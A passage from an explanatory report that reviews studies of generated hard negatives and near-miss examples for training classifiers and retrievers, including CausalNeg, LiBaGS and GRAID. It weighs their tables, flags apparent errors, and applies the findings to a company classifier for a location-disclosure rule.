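Most of the gain came from very few examples. Doubling the negatives from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points for Mistral-7B, while doubling the positives added less than one point on average. Hamdan and Yuret argue that so few wrong answers cannot teach a model much science, so the negatives must help it use knowledge it already had.

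They then kept the positive head and the questions fixed and changed only the source of the wrong answers. For a question about which substance is a compound, the negative was one of three things:

- another option from the same question, such as "salt water";
- a wrong answer to a different science question, such as "reduce the energy requirements";
- text from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano".

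Accuracy was higher when the wrong answers were more plausible. It was 81% with options from the same question. Even unrelated text gave about 70%, compared with 66% for positives only.

Those four extra points may come simply from having a second head. A negative head trained on unrelated text learns roughly how common a phrase is as an answer, regardless of the question, so subtracting its score penalises options that are merely common phrases. If that explains the four points, the fairer baseline is 70%, and plausibility accounts for the remaining 11 points.

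The eleven-point gain is large, but only part of it is likely to carry over to a concept classifier. The test options came from the same exams as the plausible negatives, so the negative head may have learned how exam writers word wrong options. This problem is worse on HellaSwag, a second benchmark, where Mistral-7B rose from 84.7% to 96.3%. A language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, so the negative head could be partly detecting machine-written text. Neither benchmark includes boundary cases from another source, or typical negatives.

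Likra's task is also easier in one respect, because it only has to rank four options, one of which is correct. A classifier for the GPS rule scores one conversation at a time and needs a threshold above which it answers yes. It is also normally a single model trained on both positives and negatives, and the two kinds of example can interfere with each other.

### Examples near the core of a class

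A study of the English word "look" seems to favour typical examples. *The Impact of Synthetic Data Augmentation on Discourse-Pragmatic Function Classification* (Sorahi, Tang and Kazemian, 2026) sorted 410 uses of the word from the British National Corpus by function. It found 287 attention signals ("look, this is important"), 71 directives ("look!"), 34 discourse markers ("look, I don't think that's right") and 18 interjections ("oh, look!"). Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote more examples of the three rarer functions. Two annotators discarded any that were ambiguous or on the border between functions.

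The researchers turned each sentence into a vector with RoBERTa. For every generated example, they computed the average cosine distance to the real training examples of the same function, then split the generated examples by distance into three equal groups. The NEAR group has the smallest distances, so its examples lie near the core of their own class and are typical examples in this report's terms. The paper sometimes describes the best examples as close to the decision boundary, which contradicts this procedure.

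The FAR group is not a set of boundary examples either, because Sorahi and colleagues did not measure distance to the other functions. A far example might lie close to another function or might just be an odd sentence. In each condition, they added generated examples until every rare function had 287, then trained a simple classifier on the vectors. The table gives averages over five divisions of the data into training and test sets. Macro F is the average F1 score across the four functions.

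| Training data | Macro F | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real examples only | 0.386 | 0.668 | 0.726 |
| With NEAR | 0.499 | 0.746 | 0.707 |
| With the middle group | 0.466 | 0.729 | 0.716 |
| With FAR | 0.474 | 0.727 | 0.695 |
| With a random selection | 0.486 | 0.729 | 0.712 |
| With an equal mix of all three groups | 0.494 | 0.748 | 0.718 |

Every kind of generated data raised macro F and accuracy in all five divisions. The differences between the kinds are much less certain. NEAR beat FAR by 0.025 in macro F, but each score varied by about 0.06 between divisions, and the significance tests compared each condition only with the real data. NEAR had its clearest advantage on interjections, with an F1 of 0.36 against 0.28 for FAR, but each test set contained only about four of them. The middle group did worst of the generated data, which is hard to explain if distance is what matters.

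The scores for individual functions also seem to contain an error. The paper reports an F1 of 0.14 for attention signals without generated data. But attention signals make up 70% of the cases, so a classifier with 66.8% accuracy must have an F1 of at least 0.69 on them. The columns for attention signals and directives are probably swapped. If they are, adding 216 generated directives raised the F1 for directives only from 0.14 to about 0.20.

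### Moving a threshold and ranking cases better

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, did not improve in any condition. For a yes/no question, it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. It depends only on the order of the scores, so moving the threshold does not change it. Accuracy and F1 also depend on the threshold.

Class balance alone can produce this pattern. Interjections make up 18 of the 410 real examples, so their odds are 18 to 392, or 0.046. After augmentation, they make up a quarter of the training set, which raises the odds to 0.333, about seven times higher. If the generated interjections resemble the real ones, a classifier trained on the larger set multiplies its odds by about the same factor. A sentence that previously had a 15% probability of being an interjection now has one of about 56%, so the classifier's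 answer changes from no to yes, even though the sentences' ranking by probability stays the same.

Sorahi and colleagues likewise conclude that the generated data moved the decision boundary without improving the underlying probabilities. None of their six conditions gave the rare classes more weight in training or lowered those classes' thresholds. Either change might have achieved much of the gain without any new text.

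Near misses should also improve the ranking. If a classifier gives both Marta Ruiz's coordinates and the father's coordinates a probability of 0.98, no threshold can separate them, so the classifier has to learn that employment matters. But near misses are also extra negatives that look positive, so they can just make the classifier predict positive less often. It would then raise fewer false alarms but also miss some breaches. AUC on a boundary test set can distinguish better ranking from fewer positive predictions.

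AUC on real conversations barely drops when a classifier ignores one of a concept's conditions, because near misses are so rare. In the earlier calculation with rare conditions, a classifier that ignored the employee condition wrongly flagged 9 conversations in 10,000. Even if it ranked all nine above the one true breach, its AUC would still be above 0.999.

### Generated hard negatives in document search

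Document search provides more direct evidence on generated negatives, because researchers can compare them with negatives from a real collection. In *dense retrieval*, a model turns queries and passages into vectors. Training moves each query closer to a passage that answers it and further from passages that don't. A hard negative here is a passage that looks relevant but doesn't answer the query. Researchers usually *mine* hard negatives by searching the collection with an existing method and taking high-ranking passages that nobody has labelled as answers.

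In *Don't Retrieve, Generate*, Sinha (2025) asked four open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters to write five hard negatives for each query. Sinha trained DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, on these negatives and on mined ones, then tested it on ten search benchmarks. BM25 mines passages that share words with the query, and a cross-encoder is a neural network that scores a query and a passage together. The scores are nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant passages rank higher in the first ten results.

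| Source of the hard negatives | Average nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Cross-encoder | 0.366 |
| BM25 | 0.359 |
| All four language models | 0.292 |
| Language models and BM25 | 0.343 |
| Language models and cross-encoder | 0.307 |

Adding generated negatives to mined ones usually made the results worse. Bigger generators did not reliably help. Negatives from the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.282, those from the 14-billion-parameter model scored best at 0.314, and those from the 30-billion-parameter model scored 0.290. The 0.314 figure is doubtful because the 14-billion-parameter model's scores match those for the same negatives combined with BM25 to three decimal places on seven of the ten benchmarks, which suggests a copying error.

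The generated negatives were also similar to the correct passages, with most cosine similarities close to 1. Sinha suggests that some may have answered the query, which would be the same mistake as in BARRED's conversation about the three technicians.

*SyNeg* (2024) attributed its improved retrieval to a hybrid strategy that added generated negatives and stabilised training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, used *SyNeg*'s prompts as a baseline and got mixed results. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on about 10,000 queries for each of four benchmarks. The table gives average scores, including recall, the share of relevant passages that appear in the top ten.

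| Negatives for each query | nDCG@10 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 random passages | 62.8 | 72.7 |
| 15 mined with BM25 | 64.7 | 71.7 |
| Generated only, with *SyNeg* prompts | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 15 mined and 3 generated with *SyNeg* prompts | 63.1 | 70.3 |
| 15 mined and 3 generated by CausalNeg, the paper's own method | 66.6 | 74.1 |

The first two rows come close to a fair comparison of typical and hard negatives. Both kinds come from the same collection in equal numbers, and the tests use real documents. The hard negatives improved the ranking by 1.8 points but lowered recall by 1.0. Recall may have fallen because BM25's top results include unlabelled correct passages, so training teaches the model to reject some correct answers. BM25 selects passages by shared words, so these hard negatives are not necessarily near misses.

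### Text that misses the boundary and text that reveals its source

Zhang and colleagues trace the damage to two causes. The first is that many generated negatives were far from the boundary. When they grouped all the passages by their vectors, 24% of the generated negatives fell into clusters that contained no other kind of text. Compared with the generated negatives that mixed with real passages, these outliers were more likely to give vague background (by 25 percentage points) or drift off topic (by 14), and less likely to contain a specific wrong detail, such as the wrong person or date.

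The other cause is that a classifier can separate positives from negatives by style alone if a language model wrote all the negatives and every positive comes from the real collection. At test time, every passage comes from the real collection, so style doesn't help rank them. This explains how training on generated negatives alone could produce scores close to zero. Sinha's models probably avoided such low scores because the training method also used the answers to other queries as negatives, so each batch included negatives written by people.

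Mixing in mined negatives does not fully remove the shortcut. During this kind of training, a negative's influence is proportional to its weight,

*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/τ)

where *s*ᵢ is its similarity to the query, τ is a constant, and the sum covers the correct passage and all the negatives. The average weight of the generated negatives fell from 0.058 to 0.00004 over the course of training, while that of the mined ones fell only to about 0.009. The model had learned to dismiss the generated text.

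A falling weight would also be expected if the model had properly learned to reject these passages. The paper also reports that the gradients of the generated negatives grew and disrupted training, but this is weak evidence of harm because a negative's gradient affects training only in proportion to its weight, which is almost zero late in training. The lower test scores are better evidence, and most of the harm probably happens early, while the weights are still large.

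The same shortcut can affect a concept classifier. Suppose the parcel company trains on 500 real breaches, 100 generated breaches, 100 real negatives and 500 generated near misses. A classifier could get 1,000 of the 1,200 labels right, or 83%, just by detecting whether a language model wrote the conversation. In use, it would miss breaches written in an unfamiliar style and flag harmless messages from real customers. The company can prevent this by keeping the share of breaches the same among real and generated conversations. If it writes each near miss from a generated breach and keeps both, half of the generated conversations will be breaches, and it only has to match that share among the real ones.

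### Breaking one requirement and disguising the source

CausalNeg treats relevance as a conjunction, like the GPS rule, so a passage answers a query only if it meets every requirement in it. The method generates negatives in three steps:

1. A language model explains why the correct passage answers the query and lists the requirements that the passage meets.
2. For each requirement, it chooses a way to break it. It can substitute a related but wrong entity, shift to a neighbouring topic, or violate a limit such as a date.
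3. It writes a passage that breaks the chosen requirement and meets the others, using sample passages from the collection as a guide to style. It also records which requirement the passage breaks.

This is essentially the earlier procedure for near misses, with a query in place of a written definition. It reduced the share of generated negatives in clusters of their own from 24% to 3%. Their average similarity to the query fell from 0.631 to 0.516, close to the 0.529 of mined negatives. Since the better negatives were less similar to the query, similarity is a poor guide to whether a negative lies near the boundary.

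To discourage the source shortcut, Zhang and colleagues also add a term to the training loss:

(*P* − 3/18)² − *H*

Here *P* is the generated negatives' share of the total weight of all negatives, and 3/18 is their share by number. The entropy *H* is highest when the generated negatives have equal weights. This term affects only the vectors of the generated passages, not those of the mined negatives.

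*SyNeg* prompts hurt performance most on TriviaQA, and the results there show the effect of each part of the remedy separately. With mined negatives only, nDCG@10 was 56.8.

| Generated negatives added | Without the extra term | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| From *SyNeg* prompts | 53.2 | 57.1 |
| From breaking one requirement | 57.6 | 59.0 |

Breaking one requirement raised the score by 4.5 points without the extra term and by 1.9 with it. All four cells have the same number of negatives, which makes this one of the better comparisons available. Some of the gain may come from the sample passages in step 3, which made the generated text less distinctive. The experiment also compares careful near misses with failed attempts at hard negatives, and has no arm with deliberately typical generated text.

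### Choosing examples by distance and coverage

Another approach is to generate many candidates and select the useful ones. *LiBaGS* (Moturu, Goldenberg and Taati, 2026) selects candidates that lie near a classifier's decision boundary in places where real data is scarce. Each candidate gets an importance *r*, the product of its closeness to the boundary, the classifier's uncertainty and the candidate's resemblance to real data.

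To decide how many synthetic examples to put in each region, they assume that the error in a region with *c* real examples and *t* synthetic ones is *r*/(*c* + *t*). One more synthetic example then reduces the error by about *r*/(*c* + *t*)². With a limited budget, the best plan makes this reduction equal, at some value λ, in every region that receives any examples. Solving for *t* gives

*t* = √(*r*/λ) − *c*

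or zero if the result is negative. If λ is 0.0004, a region with an importance of 0.36 should have 30 examples in total. It gets 28 synthetic ones if it has 2 real ones, and only 5 if it has 25. A region with an importance of 0.04 should have 10 in total, so it gets none if it already has 25.

The table gives accuracy on three small tasks. "Two moons" is an artificial problem with two crescent-shaped classes. The researchers deliberately left a gap in its real data near the boundary. All three selection methods added the same number of examples.

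| Synthetic examples | Two moons | Handwritten 3s and 8s | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6 | 93.9 | 80.4 |
| Random candidates | 93.0 | 94.9 | 81.2 |
| Most uncertain candidates | 94.3 | 93.9 | 80.8 |
| LiBaGS | 94.5 | 95.4 | 81.6 |

LiBaGS beat random selection by 1.5 points on the task with a built-in gap and by about half a point on the others. With only five runs per method and standard deviations of 1.6 to 3.2 points, the smaller gains could be due to chance. On the digits, accuracy rose but AUC fell from 0.991 without synthetic data to 0.987 with LiBaGS, so that gain may come from another shift in the threshold.

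On the digits, selecting the most uncertain candidates did no better than adding none. An uncertain candidate may duplicate existing data or may not resemble either digit, so Moturu and colleagues include the other criteria. LiBaGS also blends each label near the boundary with the classifier's probabilities. This would be risky for a written concept because a classifier that ignores the employee condition is confident about the father's conversation, so the method would treat that example as far from the boundary and give it little importance.

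The coverage formula could still be useful if each region is a condition of the definition. If the company already has 25 real conversations with rough distances and none about relatives, it should spend its budget on examples about relatives.

GRAID, a system from the bank Capital One, also combines coverage with unusual cases. Rad, Purpura and colleagues (2025) used it to train classifiers that sort harmful text into four categories, such as illegal activities and insulting language. First, a language model writes new text guided by the category and a vector computed from an existing example, so the new text covers similar content. Another model then rewrites the examples to make them harder to recognise. A judge checks that each rewrite keeps its category and follows the instructions, and a separate test rejects rewrites too similar to the original.

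The table gives macro-averaged F1 for two kinds of classifier on two benchmarks.

| Training data (examples per category) | BeaverTails, ModernBERT | BeaverTails, RoBERTa | WildGuard, ModernBERT | WildGuard, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (600) | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| With first stage (1,200) | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| With both stages (2,400) | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
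| With both stages, second unchecked (2,400) | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The second stage doubled the amount of data, so its gain of 0.01 to 0.04 could come from quantity alone. The last row is a fairer comparison because it has the same size. In that comparison, checking the rewrites added 0.01 to 0.05, and on BeaverTails with ModernBERT, including unchecked rewrites did worse than leaving them out. The rewrites all keep their original label, so they are atypical positives. The experiment has no near misses, so it cannot measure their value.

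Lago and colleagues compared subsets that each contained one third of a generated sentiment dataset. They trained RoBERTa on each subset and tested it on Yelp reviews. The table shows accuracy averaged across data from four generators. "Correctness" is how often a classifier predicted an example's given label during training.

| Third of the generated data | Average accuracy on Yelp |
|---|---|
| Random | 36% |
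| Highest confidence | 24% |
| Highest correctness | 40% |
| Hard examples, chosen in two ways | 31% and 34% |

The third of the data with the highest correctness did as well as the full datasets. Choosing by correctness also removes many wrong labels, which may matter more than difficulty. These results are averages, and generators differed widely. Several subsets scored exactly 20%, which is chance for five ratings, while the hard examples from Gemma 12B scored 48% and 50%, better than any other third of that model's data. Hard examples may therefore be worth using when their generator labels them correctly.

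### The share of boundary examples

None of these studies establishes the best proportion of boundary examples for a concept classifier. In search, using more generated negatives generally helped once they were good. On TriviaQA, Zhang and colleagues gained 0.9 points over mined negatives by adding CausalNeg's negatives to 10% of the queries, and the score kept rising as the share of queries increased to 100%. Increasing the number of generated negatives per query from three to ten raised nDCG@10 from 59.0 to 60.7, with a slight dip at four and five, perhaps because the additional negatives broke less important requirements. This also increased the total number of negatives, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the proportion.

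*LLM-Guided Hard Negative Mining for Structured Product Data Matching* tested five factors in matching product listings, including the proportion of hard negatives. The best setting created negatives by swapping one component of a product for another and used them at a ratio of 4:1. It ranked the correct match first only 4.4% of the time, about the same as the 4.5% ceiling the method was meant to overcome. But it needed only a tenth of the labelled data, which is a stronger reason to use the method than its accuracy.

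Letting near misses dominate the training set can make the classifier underestimate the chance of a breach in ambiguous cases. Suppose that when the company's chatbot gives one person's coordinates, the person is an employee 95% of the time. If half of such conversations in the training set are near misses, the classifier learns that the chance is only 50%. This doesn't affect clear cases, where the text identifies the person as a driver or a father. But when the assistant writes only "Sam is at 51.5072, −0.1276", the classifier's odds of a breach are 19 times too low. Choosing the threshold on real conversations and keeping enough typical breaches in the training set each correct some of this error.

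A cautious way to choose the proportion is to start small and increase it as long as scores on all three test sets don't fall. Joshi and He's results support starting small, since edits of a single type did little harm when they made up 10% of a large dataset.

### Models that read definitions better

Near misses don't help a model that already applies every condition correctly, so they should help less as models get better at applying definitions. BERT's smaller gain from edited film reviews is consistent with this, as are GPT-5-mini's high scores on three of BARRED's four tasks with only the rule in its prompt.

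Hamdan and Yuret's results are less clear. The weakest of their three models gained the most from negatives, 18 points compared with 15 for the strongest, but negatives removed a similar share of the remaining errors in all three, between 41% and 46%. The models are small and come from two families, and the questions test science knowledge, so the results are weak evidence of how a leading model of 2026 would handle a company's rules.

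Models that understand the rule better also produce better data, because they break the intended condition more often when generating near misses and catch more of the failures when judging them. A small classifier that never sees the rule's text has to learn every condition from examples, so it could gain more from near misses as the models that write them improve, while the gain for the large model may shrink. To test this, one would train a range of models on matched sets of typical and boundary examples, with and without the rule in their input.
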